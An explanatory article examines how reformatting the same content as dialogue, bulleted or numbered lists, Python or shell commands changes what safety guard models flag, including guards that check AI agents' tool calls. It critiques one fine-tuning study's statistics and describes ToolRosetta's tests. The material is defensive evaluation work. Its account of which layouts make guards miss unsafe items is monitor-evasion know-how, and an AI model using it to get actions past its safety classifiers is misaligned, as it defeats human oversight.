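# How input format changes what safety classifiers detect: bullets, numbering and code wrapping

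## Safety classifiers, input formats and error rates

A safety classifier, or guard model, is a machine-learning model that labels text as safe or unsafe. Companies run these models alongside chatbots and AI agents to catch harmful requests and harmful output. The same content can reach a classifier in many layouts, such as a dialogue with speaker labels, a bulleted list, a numbered list or a block of Python code. Classifiers sometimes judge these versions differently, even though a person would usually judge them alike. The size and direction of the difference depend heavily on how one measures it.

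### Where a classifier sits

Artificial Analysis' *Benchmarking guardrail models for safety, refusal, and latency* distinguishes input guards from output guards. An input guard checks the user's prompt before it reaches the chatbot's main model, and blocking a prompt there also saves the cost of answering it. An output guard checks the reply, which matters when an innocent-looking request has produced a harmful answer. Some products use only one.

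AI agents add a third place to use a classifier, which is on tool calls, the agent's requests to run a command, edit a file or use another program. Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* describes a classifier that reviews each tool call of the company's coding agent before it runs, looking for destructive actions such as mass deletion of files. Auto mode became the default on four subscription plans in August 2026, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*. The text that such a classifier judges is often already code, so format may affect detection even when nobody has rewritten the input.

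### Guards that write and guards that score

A generative guard is a language model that writes its verdict. A current example is NVIDIA's *Nemotron 3.5 Content Safety Model* (2026), which has 4 billion parameters. It writes one line labelling the user's prompt and, if there is a reply, another labelling the reply. It can also list the categories of harm involved. A developer can supply a custom policy and have the model write some reasoning before the labels.

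An encoder guard reads the whole text in one pass and outputs a number for each possible label instead of generating text, which makes it much faster than a generative guard. *GLiNER Guard* (Minko, Sadiekh and Kokuykin, 2026) reports 0.019 seconds per request for its fastest encoder, against 0.744 seconds for WildGuard, a generative guard with 7 billion parameters. But the encoders were less accurate. On the paper's safety benchmarks, the best encoder averaged 76.9 on F1 and the best generative guard averaged 86.4. F1 is a score out of 100 that combines the share of unsafe items caught with the share of flags that were right. The encoders fell furthest behind on model replies and on languages other than English.

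Some guards mix the two designs. Mistral AI's *Introducing Shieldstral*, from August 2026, presents a language model with 3 billion parameters that answers a yes/no question about the content. Software reads the raw scores that the model gives to the words "yes" and "no", z_yes and z_no, and turns them into a single safety score:

s = exp(z_yes) / (exp(z_yes) + exp(z_no))

If the question is whether the content is harmful, a score above 0.5 counts as unsafe.

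If a safety classifier returns only a verdict, a tester can't see score changes that don't cross the threshold. Suppose the threshold for "unsafe" is 0.5 and a new layout raises a score from 0.10 to 0.20. The verdict stays "safe", so only a tester with access to the score will notice the change. The same increase from 0.45 would change the verdict to "unsafe".

### The layers of text

A guard model reads more than the content it classifies. Meta publishes the full prompt for Llama Guard 4, a generative guard with 12 billion parameters. The outermost layer is the chat template, whose special markers open the text, enclose each speaker's role and close each turn. Inside it, a task line specifies whether to check the user's messages or the agent's. Next comes the policy, by default a list of fourteen categories from violent crimes to code interpreter abuse. The conversation follows, with each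 message labelled User or Agent, and then an instruction to assess only the last message. The tags that separate the policy from the conversation are ordinary text, not special tokens in the model's vocabulary, so the guard has to use wording alone to identify where the policy ends and the conversation starts.

Mistral AI's *Shieldstral 1.0 3B* specifies a shorter version of the same arrangement, with a fixed system message followed by an instruction that sets the context and strictness, the yes/no question, and a field for the document to judge.

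Changing any of these layers could change a verdict, and a stricter instruction should. Format sensitivity, in the narrower sense, concerns the innermost layer. The policy and the chat template stay as the developer documented them, and only the written form of the content differs. A serialisation is the way content is laid out as one string of text, and a template is a fixed rule that turns content into a serialisation. This kind of template is separate from the chat template, which belongs to the model. *Shieldstral* (2026) lists seven families of layout for a single prompt and reply, including square brackets, XML tags, Markdown bold and no labels.

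### One conversation in four forms

A user planning a trip tells a chatbot, "I have four days in Lisbon in May. Where should I stay?" The chatbot replies, "Alfama is old and hilly. Belém is flat and close to the museums." The user says, "The second one. How do I get there from the airport?" and the chatbot answers, "Take the metro to Cais do Sodré, then the train." Finally, the user asks, "Does that run after midnight?" and the chatbot replies, "Usually, but check the timetable."

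In dialogue form, the classifier receives all six messages in order, each with its speaker's label in front. The other three forms below follow templates that Kim (2026), in *Defensive M2S*, used to shorten long conversations for guard models. The bulleted list is:

```
- I have four days in Lisbon in May. Where should I stay?
- The second one. How do I get there from the airport?
- Does that run after midnight?
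```

The numbered list swaps the hyphens for numerals:

```
1. I have four days in Lisbon in May. Where should I stay?
2. The second one. How do I get there from the airport?
3. Does that run after midnight?
```

The Python version puts each message into a variable:

```
def conversation():
    user_turn_1 = "I have four days in Lisbon in May. Where should I stay?"
    user_turn_2 = "The second one. How do I get there from the airport?"
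    user_turn_3 = "Does that run after midnight?"
```

| Form | Order of the turns | Speaker labels | Assistant's turns | What the template adds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dialogue | Kept | Kept for both speakers | Kept | Nothing beyond the labels |
| Bulleted list | Kept by position | Lost | Lost | Hyphens |
| Numbered list | Kept by position and number | Lost | Lost | Numerals |
| Python | Kept by position and variable name | Kept for the user, inside the variable names | Lost | A function header, variable names, quotation marks |

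The biggest loss is the assistant's replies, which all three short forms drop. Without them, nobody can tell what "the second one" refers to, and in the numbered list it looks like a comment on item 2. Kim drops the replies deliberately, arguing that harmful intent is mainly in the user's messages and that the replies take a lot of processing but add little information. On the test conversations, for a guard called Qwen3Guard, the full dialogue averaged 3,231 tokens (the word fragments that a language model reads), compared with 173 for the bulleted version, 174 for the numbered version and 285 for the Python version.

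A bulleted list contains only about a twentieth of the dialogue's text, so if the classifier's verdict changes between the two, the missing text is at least as likely a cause as the hyphens used as bullets. Comparing bullets with numbers isolates the effect of formatting much better, because the wording is identical and the length differs by about one token. Python falls somewhere in between, because it keeps the user's words but surrounds them with text that looks like a program.

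Testers want label-preserving changes, which are edits that don't affect the correct safety label. Replacing hyphens with numerals almost always preserves the label. Deleting the assistant's turns preserves it only if those turns contained nothing unsafe and didn't alter the meaning of the user's messages, which someone has to check for each item.

### Error rates and operating points

A classifier can go wrong in two ways, and each has its own rate. Recall, or the true-positive rate, is the share of unsafe items that the classifier flags. The false-negative rate is the share of unsafe items that it misses, so it equals one minus recall. The false-positive rate is the share of safe items that it wrongly flags:

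recall = flagged unsafe items / all unsafe items

false-positive rate = flagged safe items / all safe items

A model's error rates depend on the data it is tested on. NVIDIA ran its guard model on three sets of ordinary image questions that the company assumed were entirely safe, and the false-positive rate was 6% on one set and 0.1% on another. A comparison between formats therefore has to use the same items in each format.

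Recall and the false-positive rate also depend on the threshold. Lowering it flags more items, both safe and unsafe, so neither rate can fall. The resulting pair of rates is the classifier's operating point. *Beyond Red-Teaming* (2026) tests one small BERT-based guard on the same items at two thresholds. At 0.48, the guard caught 86% of unsafe items, and 90% of all its verdicts were correct. At 0.13, it caught every unsafe item, but only 70.5% of its verdicts were correct. The published precision (the share of flagged items that were unsafe) implies that the false-positive rate rose from 6% to 59%.

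Guards that write their verdicts as text also have operating points, though coarser ones. Qwen3Guard has three labels: safe, unsafe and controversial. Harsh, Sarmah and Pasquali (2026), in *Benchmarking Open-Source Safety Guard Models*, found that counting "controversial" as unsafe raised its recall from 46.75% to 83.97%, although the model's outputs were unchanged. Precision fell from 89% to 69%, which on their data means the false-positive rate rose from about 7% to about 46%. If a format change raised recall by a similar amount and only recall were reported, the rise could likewise reflect a general shift towards flagging, with no improvement in telling safe from unsafe.

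Now suppose that a tester writes 100 unsafe and 100 safe items in two formats and runs both versions through one classifier. In format A, the classifier flags 80 of the unsafe items and 10 of the safe ones. In format B, it flags 90 and 30. Recall has risen from 0.80 to 0.90, and a report that gave only recall would call format B an improvement. Balanced accuracy averages recall with the share of safe items that the classifier correctly leaves alone:

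format A: (0.80 + 0.90) / 2 = 0.85

format B: (0.90 + 0.70) / 2 = 0.80

Format B is worse by balanced accuracy, which treats missed unsafe prompts and false alarms as equally bad. A hospital or a children's service might reasonably weigh them differently. But format B's trade-off is usually even worse in real traffic, because most prompts are safe. In ToxicChat, a set of real user prompts that Artificial Analysis used, about 7% are toxic. In 1,000 prompts with that mix, format A would catch 56 of the 70 unsafe ones and raise 93 false alarms. Format B would catch seven more unsafe prompts, for a total of 63, but raise 186 more false alarms, for a total of 279.

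With a lower threshold, the classifier in the example might also have reached 90 and 30 in format A, which would mean that format B only moved the operating point. It might also have done better or worse in format A than in format B. To find out, a tester needs the classifier's scores and has to compare recall in the two formats at the same false-positive rate. The choice of that rate can matter a great deal. Na (2026), in *Do Safety Guardrails Need to Reason?*, compared an encoder with a guard that writes out its reasoning first. Their F1 scores were almost equal, but at a 1% false-positive rate the encoder caught 44.8% of unsafe items and the reasoning guard caught 10.1%.

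### Flips, noise and placebos

Totals also don't show what happens to individual items. A verdict flip is a change of label between two versions of the same item. In the example above, the totals imply at least 30 flips among the 200 items, but there could be as many as 70 if format B missed some of the unsafe items that format A caught and made up for them on other items. A classifier can have the same error rate in two formats and still label a large share of the items differently, which is a problem for anyone who has to explain a particular decision.

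The noise floor is how often a classifier changes its verdict when the same input is run again. It should be close to zero for an encoder, but it can be substantial for a guard that samples its reasoning at random. When Na re-sampled such a guard's reasoning and took a majority vote, the verdict changed on about 5% of inputs. If switching to bullets flipped 5% of that guard's verdicts, the bullets might have had no effect.

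Any edit may flip some verdicts, so the effect of a format change can be compared with that of a placebo, a trivial edit such as adding a space at the end of the text. If the trailing space flips 4% of verdicts and the bulleted list flips 6%, only about two percentage points appear specific to bullets, and a statistical test is needed to tell whether even that difference is more than chance. *ToolRosetta* (2026), a study of guards that judge agents' tool calls, ran each remotely hosted guard only once per input, so it counts an effect only where it exceeds the placebo's.

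### One tested format, many deployed ones

Published scores for guard models mostly come from one format. Artificial Analysis ran each model on 7,232 prompts, following its developers' documentation and leaving the slot for the assistant's reply empty. This is a fair way to compare models, but it doesn't show how they would handle a pasted list or a log file. The firm wants future tests to cover multi-turn conversations and tool calls. Harsh and colleagues also used only prompts when they compared fourteen guard models on 79,331 samples.

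Deployed classifiers get less uniform material. Users paste in meeting notes and spreadsheets, developers shorten conversations to save money, and agents write the same action sometimes as JSON (a standard notation for structured data) and sometimes as a shell command. *ToolRosetta* concludes that an operator cannot tell from a guard's score on JSON calls how often it will block or miss actions once the agent writes code. Errors matter more where classifiers work in sequence. OpenAI's *Technical Report* (2025) covers gpt-oss-safeguard, a pair of guards that reason from a written policy. It explains that the company's internal version is too slow to run on everything, so smaller, faster classifiers select what it assesses. If one of those misses an unsafe item because of its layout, the stronger model never assesses it.

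## Classifiers fine-tuned on bullets, numbers or Python code

In experiments by Kim, one fine-tuned version of Qwen3Guard caught 93.8% of a set of harmful conversations formatted as bulleted lists. Another version caught 33.6% of the same conversations, with the same wording, formatted as numbered lists. The two versions were also trained differently, and the paper's other results suggest that the difference in training accounts for most of the 60-point gap.

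### The training runs

Format sensitivity was a side issue in Kim's work on making guards cheaper to run. The method, Defensive M2S ("multi-turn to single-turn"), fine-tunes a guard on conversations condensed like the Lisbon example. The three templates come from earlier research on condensing long conversations into one message.

The experiment used three generative guards with 8 billion parameters each: Llama Guard 3, Qwen3Guard-Gen and NVIDIA's *Llama-3.1-Nemotron-Safety-Guard-8B-v3* (2025), or Nemotron for short. The training set had 779 conversations, 385 unsafe and 394 safe, each with at least eight user messages. The unsafe ones came from collections of attempts to make chatbots misbehave, and the safe ones from HH-RLHF, a corpus of conversations for training chatbots.

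Kim fine-tuned the guards with QLoRA, a cheap method that freezes a model's existing weights, stores them at 4-bit precision and trains a small add-on called an adapter. For a frozen weight matrix W with input x, the output becomes:

output = W x + (α / r) B A x

The adapter consists of the matrices A and B. The rank r is their shared inner dimension, and a low r keeps them small. α scales the adapter's contribution, which the formula doubles when r = 16 and α = 32. Each layer of the guard had an adapter on each of its four attention matrices.

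Each run made three passes through 779 conversations, at 16 conversations per update, which came to about 147 updates and took around half an hour. By comparison, the Qwen team's *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025) puts the guard's original training set at more than 1.19 million examples.

Fine-tuning results also depend partly on chance. A random seed is the number that starts a program's random-number generator, and it typically determines the adapter's starting values and the order of the training examples. The spread between runs that differ only in their seed indicates how much of a result is due to chance. Kim trained each configuration with three seeds. Each guard had five configurations: one for each of the three templates, one with all three mixed, and a baseline that the paper describes as trained on full conversations.

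### The main test

SafeDialBench, the main test, is a public benchmark of more than 4,000 multi-turn dialogues in Chinese and English, spread over 22 scenarios. It measures how safely chatbots behave when a user tries to get them to behave unsafely over several messages. Kim's description matches the original on the six areas of safety and the seven attack strategies. Kim gives the full size as 4,053 dialogues but tests on 2,037, about half. That would be consistent with testing in only one of the two languages, though Kim doesn't explain the selection. The 2,037 items fall into six categories of harm, from violence (412 items) to self-harm (270), and all count as unsafe.

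Testing guards on a chatbot benchmark assumes that a guard should flag all of these dialogues in every form. This is reasonable for the full dialogues but less certain once the replies are removed, because a careful person might call some of the condensed versions safe. The problem affects all three templates about equally, since they keep the same messages.

### Recall when each template has its own model

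The table gives Kim's main results, as mean recall in percent over three runs, plus or minus the standard deviation between runs.

| Guard | Full conversation | Bullets | Numbers | Python |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 | 75.1 ± 14.3 | 24.1 ± 5.3 | 24.5 ± 4.8 | 17.2 ± 1.2 |
| Nemotron | 99.0 ± 1.3 | 67.6 ± 23.8 | 87.8 ± 8.7 | 82.9 ± 4.3 |
| Qwen3Guard | 54.9 ± 0.0 | 93.8 ± 1.7 | 33.6 ± 2.7 | 30.6 ± 4.1 |

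No template is best for all three guards. Bullets give Qwen3Guard its highest recall and Nemotron its lowest, and they do about as well as numbers for Llama Guard 3. This suggests that bulleted lists do not make harmful content easier to recognise in general. Kim concludes that each guard has templates that suit it, and advises matching the template to the model.

That advice is about which template to train on. It doesn't show that an existing guard would react differently to bullets and numbers, because each cell in the three right-hand columns comes from a different set of trained models. The 93.8% is from models trained and tested on bullets, and the 33.6% is from models trained and tested on numbers.

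Write R(bullets, numbers) for the recall of a guard that trained on bullets and reads numbered lists in the test, and so on for the other combinations. The gap in the table then has two parts:

R(bullets, bullets) − R(numbers, numbers) = [R(bullets, bullets) − R(bullets, numbers)] + [R(bullets, numbers) − R(numbers, numbers)]

The first bracket measures format sensitivity in the ordinary sense, the effect of changing the layout for the same guard, while the second measures the effect of changing the guard's training on the same layout. Splitting Qwen3Guard's 60 points between the two requires R(bullets, numbers), the recall of the bullet-trained guard on numbered lists. Kim doesn't report this value, or any other result for a guard trained on one template and tested on another.

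### Recall when one model reads all three templates

Kim's tests of the models trained on a mixture of templates provide a partial answer. Kim tested each model on all three templates, so within each row the weights are the same and only the layout of the test items differs.

| Guard | Bullets | Numbers | Python | Largest gap, same weights | Largest gap, separate models |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
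| Llama Guard 3 | 23.5 ± 2.5 | 24.1 ± 2.7 | 16.9 ± 3.0 | 7.2 | 7.3 |
| Nemotron | 40.3 ± 43.5 | 37.8 ± 39.7 | 43.2 ± 30.6 | 5.4 | 20.2 |
| Qwen3Guard | 31.4 ± 7.9 | 30.2 ± 9.1 | 27.2 ± 6.0 | 4.2 | 63.2 |

For Qwen3Guard, the gap between the best and worst templates shrinks from 63.2 points to 4.2, and bullets and numbers end up 1.2 points apart. Nemotron's gap shrinks from 20.2 points to 5.4. Llama Guard 3's gap was already small and hardly changes.

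The two tables also contain a comparison in which the layout doesn't change at all. Qwen3Guard's recall on bulleted lists was 93.8% after training on bullets alone and 31.4% after training on the mixture. The test items were the same, down to the hyphens, and recall still differed by 62 points. So a change in fine-tuning can produce a gap as big as the headline one without any change in what the guard reads. (Whether mixing formats in training is a good remedy for format sensitivity is a separate matter, on which there is better evidence.)

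The 4 to 7 point gap may understate how much format affects an ordinary guard. These models were trained on all three templates, which could have made them less sensitive to the differences than a guard used as released. They were also poor classifiers, with average recall between 17% and 43%. Similar averages can hide many inputs whose verdict changes with the format.

Nemotron's averages are especially hard to interpret. Its mean recall on bulleted lists combines at least one guard that worked well with one that barely worked. The three runs had a mean of 40.3 and a standard deviation of 43.5. Because recall can't be negative, the best run must have caught between 86% and 91% of the lists, and the worst no more than about 15%.

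The standard deviations in this table mostly measure how good or bad each run was overall, which affects all three templates together, so they don't show whether the remaining gaps are real either. Checking that would require the differences between templates within each run, but Kim publishes per-run results only for the baseline and the models trained on one template.

The best evidence that layout itself has an effect comes from Llama Guard 3. Its recall was about 7 points lower on Python than on either kind of list, whether each template had its own model or all three shared the same weights. In the separate-model runs, Python had the lowest recall of the three templates for every seed. The guard catches only 24% of the lists, so a 7-point drop means losing nearly a third of its detections. The pattern doesn't generalise to the other guards. For Qwen3Guard with fixed weights, recall on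 Python was 3 or 4 points lower than on the lists, and for Nemotron it was the highest of the three.

### The spread between seeds

Individual runs for the other two guards, Nemotron and Qwen3Guard, show that the gaps in their scores need to be considered separately. The results are again given as recall in percent.

| Guard and template | Seeds | First run | Second run | Third run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
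| Nemotron, bullets | 42, 123, 456 | 42.6 | 90.1 | 70.0 |
| Nemotron, numbers | 42, 123, 456 | 78.5 | 95.7 | 89.2 |
| Nemotron, Python | 42, 123, 456 | 87.6 | 79.3 | 81.8 |
| Qwen3Guard, bullets | 1, 2, 3 | 92.5 | 93.2 | 95.8 |
| Qwen3Guard, numbers | 42, 123, 456 | 35.9 | 34.4 | 30.6 |
| Qwen3Guard, Python | 42, 123, 456 | 30.0 | 26.8 | 34.9 |

Nemotron's bullet runs differ in recall by up to 47.5 points. Nearly all of that spread comes from training, because the sampling error for a single run is about one point with 2,037 test items. With the same training recipe, one seed produced a guard that missed 10% of harmful conversations, and another produced a guard that missed more than half.

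On average, Nemotron's recall was about 20 points higher with numbers than with bullets. To see whether that is more than luck, one can compare the gap with its standard error, which combines the spread of the two sets of runs:

gap = 87.8 − 67.6 = 20.2

standard error = √(23.8² / 3 + 8.7² / 3) ≈ 14.6

gap / standard error ≈ 1.4

With three runs per template, a ratio of 1.4 is unremarkable. If the two templates were equally good, a gap at least this large would occur by chance more than a quarter of the time, according to a t-test that allows for unequal variances. The 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from roughly 30 points in favour of bullets to 70 points in favour of numbers.

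A slightly more generous analysis matches the runs by seed. Fine-tuning on numbers then comes out ahead in all three pairs, by 35.9, 5.6 and 19.2 points, and the probability of a gap this large arising by chance falls to about 15%. The advantage may be real, but three runs are too few to establish it.

Qwen3Guard's gap is far too large to be explained by this kind of noise. The worst bullet run caught 92.5% and the best numbered run caught 35.9%, and the standard error of the difference is under 2 points. But the bullet runs used different seeds from the other runs. Kim's description of the method lists seeds 42, 123 and 456 for every configuration, while a footnote to the detailed results gives seeds 1, 2 and 3 for the bullet runs. No other cell has this footnote, and the paper gives no reason for the change.

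Seeds are arbitrary, so using different ones is harmless in itself, but the reason this cell has its own set matters. The runs may have come from a separate batch, perhaps at a different time or with slightly different code or settings, in which case the comparison between bullets and numbers is also a comparison between batches. Or Kim may have rerun the best configuration as a check. The paper doesn't contain enough information to tell.

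The difference in seeds matters more because the bullet result doesn't fit with the others. Across single-template and mixed training, Qwen3Guard has six average scores on condensed conversations. Five lie between 27.2% and 33.6%, and the sixth, from the run with different seeds, is 93.8%. This could be a real effect of bullets on Qwen3Guard that appears only when the guard trains on nothing else, or it could come from an unrecorded difference between batches. The 60-point figure is too uncertain to build much on until someone trains the bullet version with seeds 42, 123 and 456, or the numbered version with seeds 1, 2 and 3.

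The paper's significance tests don't help with this. Kim compares Qwen3Guard's bullet runs with the two relevant baselines but never compares bullets with numbers. The paper reports p = 0.12 for the comparison with Nemotron's baseline, which had the highest recall of all, and concludes that the two are statistically matched. But pairing the published results of the individual runs in the order listed yields p ≈ 0.03, with Nemotron's baseline ahead by about 5 points, and no other pairing yields a p-value as high as 0.12. Runs with different seeds have no natural pairing anyway. Even a nonsignificant difference would be weak evidence that the two guards are equally good, with only three runs per side.

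### Recall without false alarms

Every item in the main test is unsafe, so the test can't measure false positives. A program that answered "unsafe" to everything would score 100%. Nemotron's baseline averaged 99.0%, with one run at 100.0%, but this test can't distinguish an excellent guard from one that flags nearly any long conversation.

The same goes for Qwen3Guard's 93.8%. Training on bullets may have taught the guard to detect harm in condensed conversations, or it may have shifted its operating point so that it flags most bulleted lists, including shopping lists and meeting notes. Fine-tuning can change how readily a guard flags content. In preliminary experiments for the *Qwen3Guard Technical Report*, doubling the proportion of safe examples in a balanced training set moved some borderline items from unsafe to safe. Kim used the same mix of safe and unsafe conversations for every template,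 which rules out that cause, but 147 updates from a random starting point could easily leave different versions at different operating points.

Kim did include safe items in a smaller test set, Longturn MHJ, which has 195 long conversations (102 attacks and 93 benign). Kim used it to test only Llama Guard 3, with one seed.

| Template | Recall | False-positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| Bullets | 98.0% | 1.1% |
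| Numbers | 98.0% | 1.1% |
| Python | 98.0% | 2.2% |

The guard caught 100 of the 102 attacks with each template. It wrongly flagged one benign conversation with bullets, one with numbers and two with Python code.

This is the only place in the paper where both error rates are available, and format makes almost no difference there. But the test is too small and too easy to show much. With recall at 98%, there is little room for one template to beat another, and each conversation changes the result by about one percentage point, so a difference of 2 or 3 points could go unnoticed.

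Llama Guard 3's recall on bulleted lists was 98.0% in the main test but 24.1% on SafeDialBench. Kim suggests that generalising to more diverse attacks "requires careful template selection", but that doesn't fit these results very well, because recall on SafeDialBench was at most 24.5% with any template. The low recall seems to be due mainly to the conversations themselves or to how the test scored the model's answers.

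The smaller test has no counterpart to the two biggest effects in the main results, Qwen3Guard's success with bullets and Nemotron's instability with them. There is no published false-positive rate for either guard with any template.

### Condensed versions against full conversations

Kim gives most prominence to the comparison with full conversations. Condensing them into much shorter bulleted text raised Qwen3Guard's recall by 38.9 points, from 54.9% to 93.8%. For the other two guards, condensing lowered recall with every template. With the best template for each, Llama Guard 3 fell from 75.1% to 24.5% and Nemotron from 99.0% to 87.8%.

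These differences are weak evidence about the effect of layout because so much else changes with it. Kim acknowledges that the deleted replies may contain relevant signs, such as a chatbot starting to comply with a harmful request.

The amount of training differs as well. By the paper's accounting, a guard that judges full conversations has to train on every partial version of each one: the first exchange, then the first two, and so on. A conversation with n exchanges, each with U tokens from the user and R from the assistant, therefore adds up to:

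U + R + 2(U + R) + … + n(U + R) = n(n + 1)(U + R) / 2

The condensed version needs only about nU tokens. For the 779 training conversations, the baseline used 8.5 million tokens and the condensed version used 169,153, a ratio of about 50. The paper's larger figure of 93 also counts the tokens needed to generate the assistant's replies. The savings are substantial if the condensed guard works, but they also mean that the baseline and condensed versions were trained very differently.

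Reformatting a dialogue as a list may also change which messages the guard has to assess. According to Meta's *Model Cards & Prompt formats*, Llama Guard 3 and its successor are instructed to assess only the last message from the chosen speaker. Qwen3Guard likewise assesses the user's latest query or the assistant's response. In a full dialogue, the earlier messages are therefore just context. A bulleted list puts all of the user's messages into one, so the guard has to assess them all. If the most harmful request comes in the middle of a conversation and the final message is mild, a guard that follows its instructions could correctly pass the dialogue and correctly flag the list.

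Nemotron's documented output has one rating for the user and, if there is a reply, another for the assistant. It therefore has two chances to write "unsafe" when given a full dialogue but only one when given a list of the user's messages, which would favour the baseline. How much any of this affected the results depends on the instructions Kim gave the guards, which the paper doesn't reproduce.

Qwen3Guard's baseline recall was 54.9% on all three seeds. For three separately trained models to match this closely, they would have had to catch almost exactly the same number of the 2,037 conversations, since a tenth of a point is about two conversations. Llama Guard 3's baseline runs scored 65.8%, 67.9% and 91.5%. The most likely explanation is that the same model produced all three of Qwen3Guard's scores, either because nobody had fine-tuned it or because the adapters had failed to load. In that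 case, the 38.9-point improvement is measured against a model that wasn't fine-tuned, and some of it is probably just the benefit of fine-tuning.

### How the test reads a verdict

Kim's program searches a guard's output for the string "unsafe" and treats any output without it as safe. On a test with only unsafe items, a blank or garbled answer therefore counts as a missed attack. If fine-tuning damaged a guard's ability to answer in the expected form, its recall would fall even if it could still recognise unsafe items. This could, for example, have contributed to the near-zero run among Nemotron's mixed models.

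The search suits two of the three guards. Meta says Llama Guard 3 starts its answer with "safe" or "unsafe" in lowercase, and NVIDIA says its guard gives lowercase ratings in a short JSON record.

Qwen3Guard is a worse match. The model card for the smallest model in the series gives the output as "Safety: Unsafe", and the accompanying code searches for that spelling. In most programming languages, searches are case-sensitive by default, so a search for "unsafe" would miss "Unsafe". If the search was case-sensitive and the guard's output followed the documented format, recall would have been zero.

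It wasn't zero, so one of those conditions must have failed. Perhaps the search ignored capitals, or perhaps fine-tuning taught the guard to write "unsafe" in lowercase. In the second case, a version that learned the lowercase spelling less thoroughly would appear to miss more attacks, and some of the 60 points in the comparison between bullets and numbers could come from spelling. The guards' raw outputs would show which explanation is right.

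The "controversial" label is a problem either way, because it doesn't contain the string and so counts as safe. Harsh and colleagues found that whether this label is counted as safe or unsafe can by itself change Qwen3Guard's recall by more than 30 points.

If the 54.9% baseline came from a model that had not been fine-tuned, any attack it labelled "controversial" counted as a miss. The fine-tuned versions were trained on conversations with only two labels, so they would be less likely to use the third. Part of their apparent improvement could therefore come from using "controversial" less often, not from recognising attacks better.

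### The missing experiment

These results don't show how guards react to bullets, numbers and Python code when used as released, without fine-tuning. To test that, one would give each released guard the same conversations in every template, including plenty of safe ones. The tester would use each guard's documented prompt and read its verdicts with the developer's own code.

A version of each conversation with only the user's messages, still in dialogue form with speaker labels, would also be useful. Comparing it with the full dialogue would show the effect of deleting the replies, and comparing it with the lists would isolate the effect of layout when the replies are absent.

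This would take little compute. Based on Kim's averages for Qwen3Guard, the 2,037 SafeDialBench conversations total about 1.3 million tokens across all three templates. That is a fifth of the 6.6 million tokens in the full dialogues, which the guards have already processed.

A second experiment could reuse the existing models, running the bullet-trained Qwen3Guard on numbered lists and the number-trained one on bullets. Anyone could do this with the trained adapters and evaluation code, whose release the paper announces. If the bullet-trained guard still caught about 90% of the numbered lists, training would explain almost all of the 60-point gap. If it caught 30%, the guard would have learned something specific to hyphens. That would be a striking case of format sensitivity, though one created by Kim's own fine-tuning.

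No one has yet run either experiment on conversations. For agents' tool calls, *ToolRosetta* comes close to the first by testing existing guards on the same actions in different syntaxes and counting both false alarms and misses.

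## The same tool call written as JSON, Python or a shell command

For *ToolRosetta*, Demirkiran and Ernstberger rewrote recorded AI agent actions as Python code and as shell commands, then tested the same guards on these versions without retraining them. Guards that accept free text also judged the actions written as English sentences. Switching to Python or shell code hardly affected general-purpose models used as guards. Four of the five guards trained specially for agents blocked far more safe actions in shell form. These four still caught at least as many unsafe actions as they had in the original format, so a test that measured only recall would have missed the problem.

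### Tool calls and strings of code

A language model produces only text, so an agent acts by writing requests that other software carries out. The developer gives the model a list of tools, with a name, a description and the accepted arguments for each. An AI travel assistant might have one tool for searching flights and another for booking hotels. To call a tool, the model writes the tool's name and a value for each argument, usually in JSON, and the software runs the tool.

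Coding agents do too many different things for a list of specific tools to cover, so they mostly use one or two general tools that accept any Python code or any shell command (the kind people type into a terminal). *Decision Models as Policy Gates for Coding Agents* (2026) includes a sample request that passes an action by Claude Code to a guard. The tool is named "Bash", after a widely used shell, and the action is a string labelled "command". The guard can tell almost nothing from the tool's name and has to use the string, because the same tool can list files or delete them.

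Guards for agents judge an action in light of the user's request and the agent's earlier steps. Content classifiers can be very poor at this. Mou, Xue and colleagues found in *ToolSafe* (2026) that Qwen3Guard caught only 1.7% of the unsafe actions in one collection of agent actions. *ToolRosetta* reports no results for content classifiers, so its findings apply to them only by analogy.

*UniGuard* (Pham, Vu and colleagues, 2026) provides some support for the analogy. It reports that guards trained on prompts or replies often fail when the same safety case appears as a log of an agent's actions. But the versions of each case also differ in how much evidence the guard gets, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of form.

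### One action in five forms

The actions come from TS-Bench, a benchmark that Mou and colleagues built from recorded agent runs. Each item is one step, with the user's request, the history so far, the list of tools, the agent's next action and a safety label. The action has three lines: the agent's stated reason, the tool's name and the arguments. A harmless step for the Lisbon trip might look like this:

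```
Thought: The user wants to stay near the museums, so I will book the hotel in Belém.
Action: reserve_hotel
Action Input: {"hotel": "Belém Garden", "nights": 2}
```

The Python form keeps the first line and moves the call into a string of code:

```
Action: execute_python
Action Input: {"code": "reserve_hotel(hotel='Belém Garden', nights=2)"}
```

The shell form also keeps the first line, but uses a different tool and syntax:

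```
Action: execute_bash
Action Input: {"command": "reserve_hotel --hotel 'Belém Garden' --nights 2"}
```

The prose form replaces the last two lines with a sentence:

```
I will now book the hotel Belém Garden for 2 nights.
```

Finally, the no-rationale form drops the "Thought" line and leaves the JSON call alone.

Demirkiran and Ernstberger used an ordinary program to rewrite each tool call, and kept a new version only if a parser recovered exactly the original tool and arguments. The program could read the arguments in 6,764 of the 7,182 steps, and all 6,764 passed this check. The request, history and label stayed byte-for-byte identical, but the Python and shell forms added one entry to the list of tools, for the tool that runs the code. Because the action is the same, the original safety label still applies.

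The guarantee for prose is weaker. Gemini 3.8 Flash wrote the sentences, which had to contain every argument value word for word and leave out the tool's name. Gemini 3.1 Pro tried to recover the original call from each sentence, and Claude Sonnet 5 did the same for 600 of them. Another model, rather than a human, then reviewed the 185 sentences on which either had failed. Four of the five specialised guards don't accept the prose form because they need the tool name and arguments as separate inputs.

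The study uses one artificial style per form. No real shell has a program called reserve_hotel, and coding agents mostly run standard programs such as git. The shell form also loses the types of the arguments, so a guard can't distinguish the number 2 from the text "2". These choices make the comparison clean, but they mean the results don't estimate error rates on real shell commands.

Most of the results come from two parts of TS-Bench, AgentDojo and AgentHarm. AgentDojo has 1,220 usable steps, 352 of them unsafe. Its attacks are instructions planted in material that the agent reads, so the evidence of harm is mainly in the history. AgentHarm, where the user asks for something harmful, has 718 steps, 512 of them unsafe.

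### What the placebos measured

The whitespace placebo adds a space at the end of the action. This changed 3.4% of verdicts on AgentDojo for TS-Guard, a specialised guard, and 4.1% for Llama 4 Maverick, a general-purpose model. It changed none for Gemini 3.8 Flash.

The wrapper placebo adds the execute_python tool to the tool list but leaves the action unchanged. This tests whether a guard becomes stricter merely because the agent could run code. The published figures imply that the placebo changed about 4% of verdicts on AgentDojo for ShieldAgent, another specialised guard.

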